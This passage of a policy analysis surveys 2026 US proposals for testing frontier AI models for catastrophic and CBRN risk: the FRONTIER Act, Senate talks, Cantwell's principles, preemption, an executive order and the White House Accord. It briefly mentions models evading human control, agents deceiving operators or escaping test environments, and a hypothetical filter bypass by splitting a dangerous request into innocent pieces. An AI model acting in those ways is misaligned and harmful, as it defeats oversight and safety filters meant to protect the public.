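Under the bill, a model poses a catastrophic risk if it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way it could do so is by giving help that is "not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The definition also covers models that evade human control, which MIRI had asked for in 2024. It makes an exception for information people can find elsewhere, but not for information available only from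 other general-purpose AI models, so a company could not use this exception on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same help.

The developer would do the testing, with duties that grow with its size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a covered model | Publish a report by the day of release, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments made under its framework |
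| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor each year to check that it did |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

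Large developers would therefore have to assess their models for CBRN risk, but no federal employee would have to run a test or see the results before release. The verifiers would apply the unusual standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. For a biology-capable model, that might mean weighing faster drug discovery against the chance of an engineered epidemic. Each verifier would propose its own methods, and the Under Secretary would approve them when granting the licence.

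Suppose one of the largest developers owns the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, whose filters fail when a user splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces. The verifier finds the weakness and recommends better filters. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do, the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough, and the model can stay on sale throughout.

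If the verifier decides that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", however, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model with or without a referral. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and criminal penalties if it did so wilfully. A company under an order could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

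This power could extend to training and internal use, which the veto in the 2024 bill did not. The threshold for using it is also lower than the word "imminent" suggests, because the bill defines the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. The Secretary could probably act over a filter that lets some dangerous material through, but could also ignore the verifier's referral.

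The first report from a verifier could also take about two years, even if the first suitable licence were issued on the same day as the licensing rules. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, the largest developers would have a year after that licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could come six months later.

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verifiers, praised the bill. Trahan argued that it would put responsibility in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". But the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing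 models.

### The Senate talks and Cantwell's principles

Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Its main idea was a duty of care requiring AI companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge a block in federal court.

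A duty of care would push companies to test for CBRN risk even if the bill never mentioned testing, since failing to test would be a poor defence after a disaster. But each company would choose its own tests, and a court might not examine them until someone had been hurt. The power to block a release would require someone to produce evidence beforehand.

The negotiators had not settled who would assess the models, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described as the main dispute in the talks. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges". Cantwell, who was outside the talks but had commented on the legislation, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could be used in cyberattacks or help with biological or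 nuclear weapons. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Five days later, Thune publicly questioned whether it would get "any traction".

On 7 October Cantwell published six principles, without legislative text. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, and both the government and third parties would test the models continuously. Independent auditors would confirm that companies met the standards. These principles go well beyond the voluntary standards in S. 3952, which she had co-sponsored earlier in the year. They left open what would happen after a bad result, but a committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation.

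The same aide suggested dividing the tests by subject. Testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon "might be something where you need national security expertise", while third parties might be able to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. The case for government testing is clearest for nuclear weapons, because the answers are classified. Private specialists could judge more of the dangerous biology, since much of it is in published papers, but they might still need the government to tell them which gaps in the published record matter.

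### Should testing be compulsory?

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The signatories based their case mainly on that summer's incidents with AI agents and on whistleblowers' accounts. A law written to address those concerns could easily concentrate on loss of control and give little attention to CBRN testing.

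In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

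David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that an established company is asking for rules that will hold back its competitors. It has some force, because a company of Anthropic's size can accommodate resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. The usual answer is a size threshold that exempts smaller companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, defended it as aimed at "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The coalition that wrote to the Senate can hardly be acting for the AI companies, since it told senators that those companies "cannot be trusted" to set safety rules.

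The industry is divided. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but that does not commit their companies to a federal test. Industry groups had opposed even the June draft.

According to Roll Call, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters in September that companies could "self-police" and "self-regulate", and that they should slow down if they wanted to. He warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China.

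None of the testing bills contains a moratorium. The argument about competition with China applies better to delays before release, which differ greatly among the proposals. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period. Amodei's proposed pause of two or three months would put US developers at a real disadvantage if Chinese developers did not observe it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, answered this argument by saying that innovation and guardrails are both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

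Self-regulation also has a problem that Johnson did not address. A company that holds back a model because of a bad CBRN test result loses customers to a rival that ran an easier test or none. Even companies that want everyone to test properly might therefore be unwilling to go first. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, partly addressed this problem. He wanted the industry to work out its own rules in "a kind of Manhattan Project", after which Congress could write some of them into law, with consequences for companies that broke them.

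President Trump rejected all new controls, calling the warnings about AI a "hoax" and writing, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The government can prosecute someone who builds a weapon with a chatbot's help, but no statute lets officials see a CBRN evaluation before the chatbot goes on sale.

### The price of a federal standard

Much of the opposition to the House proposals concerned preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years unless Congress renewed the ban, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors named laws in California, New York and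 Illinois as the targets. Roll Call reported that this ban would also last three years, but the sponsors mention no time limit in their summary of the bill.

Supporters of preemption want to spare developers fifty different sets of rules. They have a good case for CBRN testing, since no state has its own nuclear weapons laboratory and pathogens cross state lines. The coalition replied that Congress should set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and should not replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law in the state assembly, signed the letter. Cantwell also opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

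The timing of preemption may matter as much as the strength of the federal checks. If preemption took effect at enactment and the first verifiers reported two years later, developers would face less outside scrutiny in the meantime than some states had planned. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal checks were working.

### What the administration does without a statute

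Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. He had been due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

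It contains no test for CBRN risk. A model that explained how to culture a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process. A bad result for a covered model would not require anyone to act. CBRN testing therefore still depends on CAISI's separate agreements with developers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not rely on developers for money, check the assessments. Trahan had similarly criticised leaving AI safety "buried inside the national security apparatus". A federal program to test AI models for nuclear risks would face the same difficulty.

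Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, according to Stan. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

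None of these deadlines requires a CBRN test, though a company could include one among its controls. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai said the deal had a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells AI audits. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the verifiers of the largest developers to hold a federal licence, which they could lose for bad work.

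### The end of the 119th Congress

If this Congress passes a testing provision before it ends on 3 January, it will most likely do so as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, and members often attach measures that could not pass on their own. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

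Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January. Cantwell is then in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where Cruz has favoured lighter regulation. Her party will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

Trump's position may be less fixed than his posts suggest. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that when the companies signed the Accord, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A law based on the Accord would rely on auditors the companies hire, while Cantwell wants weapons scientists at the national laboratories to do some of the testing. Her staff would also have to decide what happens to a model that fails.
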